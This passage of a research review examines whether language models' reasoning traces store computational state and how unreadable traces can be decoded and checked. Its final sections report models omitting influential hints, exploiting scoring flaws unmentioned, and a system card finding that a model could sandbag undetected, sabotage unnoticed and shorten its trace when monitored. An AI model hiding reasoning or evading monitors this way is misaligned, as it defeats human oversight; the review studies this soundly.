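Zhang and colleagues matched 90% of the neurons in the last layer to one of the 60 states. About 15% responded to exactly the combinations of move and previous state that lead to the state they matched. A state activated nearly the same neurons whichever route led to it, and different states shared almost no neurons. The model had in effect learned a finite state automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them.

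False states in the trace made almost no difference to accuracy unless the most recent state was false, in which case accuracy fell to 1.7%. This shows that the model relied on the last state, but random guessing among 60 states would also give 1.7%. In this task, a wrong state always leads to another wrong state, so a stricter test would check whether the model wrote the state that follows from the false one.

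After the model was trained on traces with false states, its accuracy with a false last state rose to 89.6%, and probes could still read the true previous state from its activations until the last layer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model was retrieving the state from its activations at the previous step instead of from the written token. Reasoning models that learn to catch their own mistakes may do something similar, in which case changing a token in their traces would have less effect.

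When the training traces skipped some states, probes found up to three successive states at one position, with the later ones in higher layers. A decoder that finds several values together therefore has to identify which one the model is about to write. The circuit also became less accurate on sequences longer than those in training. The model was trained on up to 20 moves and scored 99% on 20 moves, 53% on 23 and 0% on 30.

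### What large pretrained models do

In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-2 7B, which had not been trained for their task. The problems used invented categories so that the model couldn't rely on memorised facts. For example, given "Tumpuses are bright. Lempuses are tumpuses. Max is a lempus," the model had to decide whether Max is bright. The researchers divided its reasoning into ten small tasks, such as choosing the next fact, copying it, or drawing a conclusion. Keeping about 400 of the 1,024 attention heads preserved more than 90% of the original accuracy.

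Several attention heads, all in the second half of the network, wrote the same answer at once. Some read it from the question, some from the trace, and some from the worked examples in the prompt, where the same word had a different role. The model relied on heads that read its earlier reasoning when it drew a conclusion, and took the answer from the question when it copied a fact. A trace can therefore contain both tokens that store a result and tokens that repeat something the model could look up in the question.

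Large models may not compute the intermediate values at all when they answer immediately. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of seven boxes, followed by instructions to put in, remove or move objects, and asked what one box contained. If CodeLlama-13B had kept an up-to-date record of all the boxes, a probe at the last token should have been able to read each object's location. For objects mentioned in the text, this probe was less than 30% accurate, compared with about 12% for guessing. Probes for the contents of the queried box were nearly 90% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

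The model seemed to collect the relevant facts in parallel once the input showed which box mattered. It handled removal with a tag that suppressed the object as an answer for any box, including boxes the object had never left, which led to predictable mistakes. A model that answers correctly by another method may therefore not contain the true values on our list. These models wrote no intermediate steps, so the result doesn't show what they would do with a trace.

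The evidence that reasoning tokens carry state in larger models is less direct. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) finds that a model's activations change substantially as it reasons, and that the meaning of the generated tokens drives this change more than the extra computation does. In *Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs*, Rawat, Flek and colleagues (2026) compared two 7-billion-parameter models, each with and without training to reason. On a chain of particle collisions, the versions without this training stayed near chance, while the reasoning versions got almost everything right when the chain was short. With 32 particles and 32 collisions, the ordinary transformer fell to 49%, while a hybrid model scored 94%.

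Hybrid models combine attention with recurrent layers, which compress the earlier text into a fixed amount of memory, so a stored value could also reach later steps through that memory. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) tested the two routes separately by letting a model read some text, then keeping either the attention cache or the recurrent memory and resetting the other. Retrieval depended on attention, so following attention is still the right place to start in a hybrid model, although the recurrent memory might affect how the model uses a value once it has retrieved it.

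### Computation graphs

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, mapped the computation behind each reasoning step in Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced the model's MLPs with transcoders, which are trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using a small number of active features at a time. Some features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as multiplication. They then worked backwards from the output to find the features and earlier tokens that contributed most to it, and drew these as a graph with lines showing how strongly one part influenced another.

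A classifier learned to recognise mistakes from the statistics of these graphs. Given one wrong and one correct arithmetic step, it rated the wrong one as more likely to be a mistake 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the best alternative. On school maths problems, the figures were 70% and 63%. But a classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 57% on the school problems, where guessing gives 50%, so the signs of a mistake depend heavily on the task.

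The graphs also helped the researchers correct a mistake. For 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model computed 5 + 9 = 14 and then multiplied 14 by 7 too early. The graph showed an unusually active multiplication feature in the last layer. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model added 7 to get 21 and then got the correct answer, 147. This was a single hand-picked case, though the researchers corrected another mistake by amplifying a weak feature.

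Each graph covers one reasoning step but includes earlier tokens, so the graphs could be joined where the output of one step, such as the 14, becomes an input to the next. Joining them across a long trace would take a lot of computation, since Zhao and colleagues already consider their method too computationally intensive for routine checking. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) similarly notes that Anthropic's circuit tracing takes a lot of human work for each example.

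### Thought Anchors

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked at whole sentences instead, which makes it possible to study much longer traces. They used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning, and chose ten competition maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, and the 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

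Their main method was resampling. They cut the trace just before a sentence and had the model continue 100 times, then did the same with the sentence left in. They kept only the replacements that differed enough in meaning from the original sentence, and compared the answers:

Importance = D(answers with a different sentence, answers with the original)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two sets of probabilities are. For probabilities p and q, it is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all possible answers. Suppose the model answers correctly 80% of the time with the original sentence and 30% of the time with a different one, and only one wrong answer is possible. The importance is then 0.3 × log(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. If the figures were 80% and 75%, the importance would be less than 0.01.

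When measured by resampling, the most important sentences set out a plan or expressed doubt, often by returning to an earlier step. Calculations made up about a third of all sentences but mattered much less. When the researchers instead forced an immediate answer after each sentence, calculations were the most important. These results are compatible because, once the model has chosen a plan, it will usually redo a deleted calculation, so resampling attributes most of the importance to the plan. A sentence can therefore score low even if the model uses the value in it.

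In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits, which is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. Its chances of getting the right answer fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply in sentence 13, when it decided to convert the number to decimal. Forcing an immediate answer showed none of this rise, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

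The second method used attention. Some heads, which Bogdan and colleagues call receiver heads, concentrated on a few sentences, often from much earlier in the trace. These sentences were mostly plans, doubts and checks. Removing 512 of the model's 1,920 heads lowered accuracy from 64% to 28% when the researchers chose receiver heads, and to 37% when they chose other heads from the same layers. Removing 256 heads showed no clear difference between the two groups. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) later used receiver heads on a smaller model of the same kind and also found that many influential sentences were plans or reflections.

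The third method, which comes closest to following a stored value, blocks all attention to one sentence and measures how much the token probabilities in each later sentence change. In the binary problem, the model calculated in sentence 32 that the number is 419,430 in decimal. Blocking attention to that sentence strongly affected sentence 46, which introduced a check of the conversion, and sentence 59, which confirmed the result. The method also linked the first answer of 20 to the point where the model identified the conflict with 19, and to its explanation of the mistake.

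The three methods agree only weakly. Across sentences, resampling scores had a correlation of 0.22 with receiver-head scores and 0.20 with blocked-attention scores. Some disagreement is expected, since resampling includes indirect effects and blocking attention aims to measure only direct ones. Bogdan and colleagues call the work preliminary. They note that a sentence's position affects its receiver-head score, and that blocking attention gives the model an input unlike anything in its training.

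Receiver heads and blocked attention should work on unreadable traces, because neither method depends on what the text means. Resampling would have to be modified, because it uses a language model to judge whether two sentences differ in meaning, and that judgement is worthless for text like "disclaim disclaim illusions". One could instead compare how the model continues after each version of the sentence.

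### What goes wrong in long traces

Information can pass from the first sentence of a 144-sentence trace to the last through any combination of the 142 in between, which gives more than 10^42 possible paths. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) estimates how strongly each generated token depends on every earlier one and averages the results by sentence. If T is a table of these dependencies, the sum T + T² + T³ + ... covers all direct and indirect paths without listing them. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which concerns models that reason about images, argues for counting all paths because methods that follow only a few give too much credit to the latest reasoning and too little to the image. But these totals assume that influences multiply along each path and add across paths, and they measure how much one token depends on another without identifying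 which value passed between them.

Decoding errors build up, as the model's own errors do. If a decoder is 95% accurate on each event and its errors are independent, it gets all 20 events for five stored values right only 36% of the time. Checking the predicted numbers at each step helps, because a wrong link usually leads to a wrong prediction.

When a value has several copies, editing only one may not reveal the value's role, so an edit has to change all of them at once. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) found at least one highly important sentence in 87% of traces where the model wrongly agreed with the user, but in only 13% of correct ones. Correct reasoning was spread over several steps that supported each other. Deleting every copy may also fail, because the model can write the value again. Macar and colleagues therefore resample repeatedly to measure how resilient a sentence is.

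Recomputation has the same effect as an extra copy but leaves no second token to find. We can distinguish them by changing the question as well. In the running total, we could keep the stored 14 but change the starting number from 17 to 18, then delete everything after the 14. A model that reads the stored value will still answer 28, while one that starts again from the question will answer 31.

The code itself may change partway through. Take the Catalan numbers with 10 added to each, and suppose the function starts adding 20 after the third number:

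11, 11, 12, 25, 34, 62

Someone who worked out the code from the first three numbers would decode the rest as 15, 24 and 52 instead of 5, 14 and 42. A code could also change partway through a real trace, since Apollo's researchers found that the meaning of o3's odd words depended on context, and DeepSeek-V3.2's shorthand gets shorter as a trace goes on. One can test for such changes by fitting a decoder on the first half of many traces and applying it to the second half, then doing the reverse. Activations also vary with position, so a drop in accuracy is evidence of a changing code only if it is larger than the drop in the same test on readable traces.

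### How far the tools reach

Researchers have followed values from one written token to the next only in small models trained for a particular task, where they already knew what each token meant. In large pretrained models, they have studied parts of the process separately by identifying heads that read earlier conclusions, graphing single steps, and finding links between sentences. No published study appears to have followed a value through several steps of an unreadable trace.

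One obstacle is the amount of computation required. Generating 100 continuations from every sentence of a trace like those in *Thought Anchors* would take about 30 million tokens, assuming the average continuation is half as long as the trace. Many unreadable traces have no clear sentences, and resampling at every token would take almost 900 million. Much of that work may be unnecessary. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that models often settle on an answer well before they stop reasoning, and that later steps don't change its probability. Stopping once the model had settled shortened traces by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy, so a decoder can start by finding that point and ignore what follows.

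The rot-13 model from the previous section would be a good test case for the full procedure, because its code is known and the lens can already decode many of its words. The task should be a shell game with named objects, since rot-13 leaves digits unchanged and a running total would be readable without decoding. Researchers could replace one coded name with another and check whether the model moves the new object through every remaining swap.

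## Checking that a decoding is correct

A decoding of an unreadable trace can be wrong even if it gives a sensible series of steps that ends in the right answer. Other decodings may fit the same tokens equally well, and the decoder (a probe, the logit lens or a second language model) may have added some of the meaning itself. Even a correct decoding may recover values that the model never uses.

### Several decodings of one list

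Without its last entry, the shifted Catalan list is 11, 11, 12, 15, 24. One decoding subtracts 10, giving the Catalan numbers 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14. But the increases between entries are 0, 1, 3 and 9, so another reader might leave the numbers as they are and say that the list grows by powers of three. Both readings fit all five entries and differ only at the sixth, where the first predicts 52 and the second 24 + 27 = 51.

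A decoder that can give every symbol its own meaning can fit far more readings to the same text. The list contains four different symbols, so with a free choice of codebook it could stand for any five numbers of which the first two are equal. A reader can test such a codebook only when a symbol recurs and has to keep its meaning. If an odd word appears only once in a trace, a reader can give it whatever meaning is convenient.

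The ambiguity remains even when we can look inside the network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They searched for every part of the network that could compute XOR alone and found 85, with an average of about 536 consistent ways to read each part's neurons as logic gates. Larger networks had more possible explanations, but training one network on up to four functions at once reduced the number, so it is hard to predict how many a large language model would have.

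*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be mapped onto any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. A sufficiently complicated decoder could therefore produce whatever reading its maker was looking for. The rule "subtract 10" is more convincing because it has only one adjustable number.

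Some differences between decodings don't matter. Subtracting 11 from every entry and saying that the function adds 1 before multiplying gives the same predictions for any list as subtracting 10, so there is no practical reason to prefer one. Méloux and colleagues discuss a similar position, in which several explanations are acceptable if they predict what the network does and help people control it.

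### When the reader supplies the meaning

Verbalisers invent details, and language models that interpret the lens's output can fill gaps from general knowledge, as in the rot-13 and filler studies. When Brauer and colleagues told their judge models what kind of task the other model was doing, the judges' scores improved where they had room to.

People are poor at judging which sentences in a reasoning trace influenced later ones, even when the trace is in plain English. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this with traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 school maths problems. They removed one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence, always choosing the most likely token. If the new sentence had a clearly different meaning, they counted the removed one as an influence. Eighty people with university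 degrees then answered 50 questions each, choosing which of four earlier sentences had influenced a marked one.

The participants got 29.0% right, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best score was 48%. They scored 37.8% on R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen's. On 25 of the questions, at least half the participants chose the same sentence, but it was the right one only 40% of the time. (The abstract gives 42%, which isn't possible with 25 questions.)

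This result concerns what the model writes next, which may have little to do with how it gets the answer. In one example, the marked sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the right choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Removing that sentence changed how the model continued, but the model could still get the 60 from the question. Even so, if readers can't tell which sentences influenced others in plain English, their sense that a decoded trace is coherent is not a useful check.

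Language models also do badly at a related task, picking out which steps of a maths trace matter. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step changed the model's chance of reaching its final answer, using 50 continuations per step. In one trace, two steps mentioned a possible mistake in similar words, but the first had no effect and the second raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. The best judge without special training scored about a ninth of the highest score the measurement noise allowed. Training the judges helped, but much more on traces with wrong answers than on those with right ones.

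### Readable but unused

A model may not use the information that a probe finds. For example, Scalena and colleagues could read from a model's activations how far along it was in forming its answer, even during the late steps that no longer affected the result.

A probe may also succeed because of what it learned in its own training. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) calls this the attribution problem. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes reached high accuracy on control tasks with random labels.

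*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for testing many brain regions at once. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, an older language model. When BERT's weights were random, a probe could still predict, to some extent, whether a film review was positive. Random weights don't erase the differences between words, so a probe can learn which words go with which label.

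In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues tested whether a model uses the same information as a probe. The probe read truth from the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B, which was told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. The researchers split the activations into thousands of features, then ranked them by their weight in the probe and by their estimated effect on the model's answer. Only 2 of the top 16 features appeared in both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

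Part of this gap exists because the researchers chose the shared features for their estimated effect on the answer. When they chose features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap shrank to 12% versus 8.5%. The probe's own features also had a much larger effect than random ones. A probe is therefore a good way to find candidates for values the model uses, but testing each candidate still requires an intervention.

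Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, address two other weaknesses of probes. Scores for different properties aren't comparable, and a probe can appear to read one property when it is really reading another that usually occurs with it. Their encoding probe works in the opposite direction, predicting the activations from a set of known properties. They then leave out one property and measure how much worse the prediction becomes:

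Contribution = unexplained variance without the property − unexplained variance with all properties

In wav2vec2, a speech model, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. But the encoding probe predicted the activations less accurately without the speech sounds than without the speaker, so the speech sounds accounted for more of the activations.

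For an unreadable trace, the properties could be the decoded value, its position in the trace and the numbers in the question. If leaving out the decoded value made no difference, the decoding would add no information beyond the other properties. This test needs a task that allows different values at the same position. It wouldn't work on the Catalan list, where the fifth value is always 14, because a probe that seems to detect 14 could be detecting the position instead.

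Encoding probes don't show whether a model uses a property either, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a carried digit might account for a tiny share of the activations and still determine the answer. Shen and colleagues have tested the method only on speech models and BERT, not on models that write reasoning traces.

### Editing the Catalan list

Levy and colleagues include among the properties of state that changing it changes how the process continues. A decoding should predict that change. Suppose the model has written 11, 11, 12, 15, 24. If "subtract 10" is right and the model uses the list, its next sum is 42 and it writes 52. Now change the 24 to 25, which decodes to 15. Two of the five products use that entry, so the sum becomes

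1×15 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 15×1 = 44

and the model must write 54. If it ignores the list and works out the sixth Catalan number from the question, it will still write 52.

Edits can also distinguish between different ways of using the list. Another rule for Catalan numbers uses only the latest one, which has to be multiplied by 3 to get from the fifth to the sixth. A model that followed this rule would compute 15 × 3 = 45 and write 55. The table shows what each method would write next:

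| Method | No edit | 24 → 25 | 24 → 26 | 12 → 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 10 and use every entry | 52 | 54 | 56 | 57 |
| Subtract 10 and triple the last entry | 52 | 55 | 58 | 52 |
| Take the numbers at face value and add 27 | 51 | 52 | 53 | 51 |
| Ignore the list | 52 | 52 | 52 | 52 |

Only the method that adds 27 can be identified from the unedited list. Changing 12 to 13 does not change the result if the model triples the last entry, so someone who tried only that edit might conclude that the model ignores the list. Changing 24 to 26 gives a different result for every method.

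Even if the model writes 52 after every edit, the code could still be right, because the model may detect that 15 isn't a Catalan number and correct it. The Catalan numbers probably appear many times in the training data of large language models, so a real experiment should use a less familiar sequence. For example, starting the same rule from 3 instead of 1 gives 3, 9, 54, 405.

### Criteria for accepting a decoding

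These criteria run from weakest to strongest:

| Criterion | Result that fails it | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Beats mismatched traces | The decoding fits other problems' traces about as well as its own | The decoder may have recovered only the topic |
| Predicts later tokens on unseen problems | Predictions are no better without the decoding | The model may not use the decoded values |
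| Agrees with an independent method | The methods give different values, or agree no more often than on mismatched traces | The values may be present but unused |
| Predicts the effect of an edit | Later values don't change, or change in some other way | The decoding may be wrong in places nobody edited |

**Mismatched traces.** The mismatched trace should come from a very similar problem, as in the rot-13 study, and ideally from one that differs in a single number. A decoding of a sum about tungsten will easily beat a mismatched trace about presidents, even if the decoding gets every number wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends repeating the analysis with shuffled labels or randomised weights. Twenty repeats are enough for a test at the usual 5% level, because the chance of the real result beating all of them by luck is 1 in 21.

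A correct decoding should help predict later tokens. The decoder has to fix the code before seeing the new problems so that it can't adjust the meanings afterwards. On the original list, "subtract 10" passes by predicting 52, while the powers of three fail by predicting 51. The predictions should be compared with those of a language model that sees the question and the earlier tokens but not the proposed decoding. Even accurate predictions don't show that the model being decoded reads its own list, because someone who knows the code can predict tokens by solving the problem and encoding the result.

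**Independent methods.** Agreement between two decoding methods is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose each method identifies one of ten possible values correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the other nine values. They will agree half the time, and 98% of those agreements will be correct. Two language models guessing from the same question may agree just as often but give the same wrong answers. A better pair would be a translation made from the tokens alone and a probe fitted on the model's readable traces. Agreement is stronger evidence than predicting tokens only if at least one method reads the activations, because that links the decoded value to something inside the model.

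Correctly predicting the effect of an edit is the best evidence for a decoding because it tests both the code and the model's use of it. The prediction should cover every later value, since the effect may not appear in the next step. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) changed individual steps in Coconut and CODI and found that influence could skip intermediate steps. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that researchers have seldom measured the effects between all pairs of written steps. If an edit has no effect, the decoding fails this test but isn't necessarily wrong, since the model may have compensated for the change.

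A decoding that passes only the first two tests is a useful hypothesis. The edit test is needed to show that the model stores a value in the trace and uses it later.

### Models built with a known code

Nobody knows the correct decoding of a naturally unreadable trace, so researchers test decoders on "model organisms", models trained to have a particular property. The rot-13 model is one example. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses another, built to study models that recognise a test without mentioning it. The researchers made ten probes using the original model, then applied them to the organism's activations.

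When the code is known, researchers can count how often a decoder is right, how often it invents something, and which layers work best for decoding. They can also build control models. One could write random odd words that carry no content, so a decoder should find nothing. Another could write a coded value it doesn't need, so a decoder should be able to read the value, but editing it should have no effect. The people who build the decoder shouldn't know which model they have.

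Success on a model organism shows that a method can work, but not that it has worked on a particular trace from o3. Researchers tend to choose codes that are easy to describe, and often teach them using English translated into the code, as with rot-13. A code that developed during reinforcement learning would be more realistic, but researchers wouldn't have its key.

One compromise would be to use reinforcement learning on a task with known values, such as a running total, and penalise any digits or number words in the trace. The model would have to develop its own way to store the totals. Researchers wouldn't know this code in advance, but an ordinary program could calculate the correct total at every step and check the decoder's output against it.

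## Whether one text can be both state and explanation

Nobody would need to decode traces if models stored their results in plain language that also correctly described their computation. Levy and colleagues doubt that one text can do both.

### The argument for a conflict

Levy and colleagues argue that storing state competes with explaining the computation to a reader, because the tokens are the only medium for both. The most useful state might be redundant or opaque to people, and forcing it into a linear English narrative might remove information the model needs. To explain its computation, the model would also have to reason about its own reasoning while solving the problem. Levy and colleagues leave open whether one text can do both.

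Training tends to favour text that works as state over text that only explains. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes reinforcement learning as a search for the traces that most help the model reach a high-reward answer. That search doesn't favour an accurate explanation if the model never uses it.

Levy and colleagues go further and say that the information the model encodes and the information a reader extracts "must be identical". That is more than an explanation needs. In the Catalan list, the state after the fifth step is 14, and an explanation of it is

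1×5 + 1×2 + 2×1 + 5×1 = 14

A text can be both state and explanation if the model can recover the state from it and a reader can recover the explanation. For example, if a line explains a calculation and includes the result, 14, later steps can read the 14 and ignore the rest.

The explanation would be easier to trust, though, if the two contents were identical. When a model computes with the same statements that a person reads, a false statement tends to produce a wrong answer, so training on correct answers discourages it. Such training doesn't discourage errors in the four products, because a model could get 14 from the factorial formula, write the products afterwards, and do just as well on every later step. One text can therefore be both state and explanation, but any part of the explanation that the model doesn't use can be false without making its answer wrong.

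### Longer traces and harder descriptions

Competition for space between state and explanation matters only when space is limited, and a model can usually write more. Explaining six Catalan numbers in full means writing out 15 products, and explaining a hundred means writing out 4,950. But one sentence giving the rule would cover all of them, so a full explanation has to be long only when each step works differently. Space can still be limited, though, because longer traces take more time and money and developers often penalise length.

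Researchers call a trace monitorable if someone reading it can predict or detect what the model does, such as cheating on a test. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer traces are typically more monitorable. But in an Anthropic study of hints, covered below, the traces that left out the decisive hint were longer than those that mentioned it.

Describing a step is probably harder than recording its result. When a model writes 14, it only has to select the number in its last layers. The computation that produced the number involves many layers, and ordinary training doesn't teach the model to describe it. Some of that information stays available to later steps, but describing it uses layers that could have worked on the problem. People have a similar difficulty. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) cites psychological research from 1977 for the point that people's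 later accounts of their own thinking may reveal little about how they actually thought.

Descriptions written in advance are easier to get right. If a model writes "convert the number to decimal" and then does so, the sentence helped to cause the conversion. It is state because the model reads it when producing later steps, and it also correctly explains what came next. Sentences of this kind were among the most important in the resampling experiments of *Thought Anchors*. Such a sentence doesn't describe how the model's layers carried out the conversion, but every explanation stops at some level of detail. A reasonable standard is that the text gives the steps that produced the answer and omits nothing that would have changed that answer.

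### Derivations that a reader can check

A weaker requirement is that a reader can verify the derivation, whether or not the model followed it. A model might remember that the sixth Catalan number is 42 and then write out correct sums. The sums don't faithfully explain how the model got 42, but anyone who checks them can rely on the answer. A trace can also faithfully record a wrong derivation, for example when the model multiplies before it should.

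In *Typed Chain-of-Thought*, Perrier (2025) had GPT-5 write its working on school maths problems in a form that a program can check. One problem describes a raspberry bush with 6 clusters of 20 fruit each and 67 individual fruit. The model lists the three numbers, then 6 × 20 = 120, then 120 + 67 = 187. The program checks that each operation has the right kind of inputs, that the units agree (dollars can't be added to a count), and that an unbroken chain of operations connects the question to the answer.

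Under the stricter of two standards, 91.6% of the accepted attempts had the right answer, compared with 42.4% of the rejected ones. But only 112 of the 199 questions had an accepted attempt. Passing the checks also doesn't show that the operations suit the problem. All three numbers in the raspberry bush problem are counts, so 6 + 20 + 67 = 93 could pass the checks on types and units.

Perrier calls a successful check a certificate of "computational faithfulness", but concedes that the traces don't necessarily drive the model's computation. The certificate is therefore evidence about the derivation, and only weak evidence of how the model reached its answer.

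Checking the written reasoning may be enough for arithmetic, but not when there are respectable arguments for several answers. Suppose a user hints at preferring one job candidate, and the model writes a sound case for that candidate. The reader can verify every fact in it and still not learn that a different hint would have produced an equally sound case for someone else.

A text that serves as the model's computational state can more easily also be a checkable derivation than a faithful explanation. In the raspberry problem, the reader needs the 120 to check the work, and the model can use it in the next sum. Combining the two roles is most likely to work for problems that break into small steps with definite results.

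### Two views of readable traces

Kambhampati and colleagues object to calling traces "thoughts". One of their examples is the "aha moment" that DeepSeek reported in R1's traces. A person who says "aha" may have just had an insight, but when a model writes it, the next run differs from the last only because the input contains one more token. They also describe a model trained on complicated mazes. When given an open grid with no maze to solve, it often wrote extremely long traces and failed, so trace length is a poor measure of how hard a problem is.

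Kambhampati and colleagues' most practical evidence is an experiment with people who couldn't check the model's answers. Seeing a trace, or a summary of one, made participants trust an answer more whether it was right or wrong. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that trust should come from verifying the solution, and that developers should be free to optimise traces for accuracy alone, even if the traces no longer look like language. They exempt research into how the tokens help the model, so they don't object to decoding.

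Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, draw a different practical conclusion. The authors, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, give two reasons why reading traces can help to catch misbehaviour:

- Necessity: on hard enough problems, a model has to write down intermediate results, probably in words that keep roughly their ordinary meaning.
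- Propensity: models often write out their reasoning even when they could manage without it.

Models that cheat or follow malicious instructions have written things like "Let's hack" in their traces. A monitor can use such a sentence even if the rest of the trace isn't a complete explanation. Korbak and colleagues say that a model's need to reason in tokens doesn't guarantee that the tokens are readable, and that models could easily lose their tendency to write out reasoning when they don't need to. The possible causes they list include more reinforcement learning, training on the content of traces, and new architectures that reason in activations.

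The two papers are mostly about different readers of a reasoning trace. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer gains little from a plausible trace and may be misled by it. A developer looking for warning signs can learn a lot from one incriminating sentence. A trace with no such sentence is much weaker evidence, because the model may have done the incriminating reasoning in its activations.

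The remaining disagreement is over what to do next. Optimising traces for accuracy alone would give up the warnings that Korbak and colleagues want to keep. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that R1 lost some accuracy when DeepSeek made its traces more readable, but a small loss may be acceptable if the traces give useful warnings.

### What models leave out

The standard test for omissions adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful trace should mention that. Anthropic researchers led by Yanda Chen ran this test in 2025 with six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in Chen's test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it switched to the hinted answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In a separate experiment, models learned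 during reinforcement learning to exploit flaws in the scoring, and their traces mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the hint test on 12 open models with 498 questions. The models acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate depended more on model family and training method than on size. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency 35.5% of the time and hints about the user's opinion 53.9%. The low figures from 2025 therefore don't apply to every reasoning model, but even the best model failed to mention about one influential hint in ten.

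These percentages are imprecise because they depend on how acknowledgement is judged. When Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and on hints about the user's opinion some of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. Young also ran the models through OpenRouter, the service whose hosts made the R1 results on illegible text unreliable. A faulty host is unlikely to explain the whole range of rates, but the ranking of individual models needs checking on other deployments.

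Young found words referring to the hint in about 87.5% of traces but 28.6% of final answers, and suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler possibility is that final answers mention the hint less often because they are short. A model can also mention a hint without admitting that it changed the answer.

If the trace is mainly state, we would expect the model to omit a hint. Every later step can read the hint in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to write it down. But on a long problem, a later step may depend on finding the model's own intermediate results in the text. Hint tests therefore mostly measure what Korbak and colleagues call propensity, a model's tendency to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to. They don't show that models can leave out results that a long calculation needs, though a model can still write those results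 in a code.

### How far models control their traces

A model can hide its reasoning on purpose only if it has some control over what it writes in its trace. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested this control by giving 13 models ordinary benchmark problems with instructions about the trace, such as to use only lower-case letters or avoid certain keywords. The models followed the instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Some wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction but continued to do so.

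Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell with longer reasoning and with more reinforcement learning. For one version of OLMo, it fell more than tenfold during training. Telling models that someone was monitoring them increased their control only slightly. OpenAI took these results as good news for monitoring, but warned that the ability to follow formatting instructions is only a proxy for the ability to evade a monitor.

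About six months later, the results were less encouraging. Forkast, a news site, reports from OpenAI's system card that the controllability score was 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is also less likely to include incriminating information in its trace. When testers told it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes the card's finding that merely mentioning a monitor could make Astra shorten its trace disproportionately.

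OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and suggests that evasion may therefore be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That fits the distinction between necessity and propensity. Astra can leave out reasoning it doesn't need to write, and it needs to write less than its predecessors did because it does a lot of reasoning without writing it down.

More control over its trace could in principle help a model explain itself too. A model that can't keep its trace in lower case on request may not be able to describe its steps more fully either. But a user who asks Astra for a fuller account can't easily tell whether the additions are true.

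### Rewarding traces that predict the output

Ordinary training sometimes makes traces more informative as a side effect. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found such gains from reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, although very hard training tasks produced almost none. When traces were more monitorable, the model often attended less to the trace and more to the prompt while answering, which supports Levy and colleagues' worry. Attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses, but some of the traces most informative to a reader may have mattered less to the answer.

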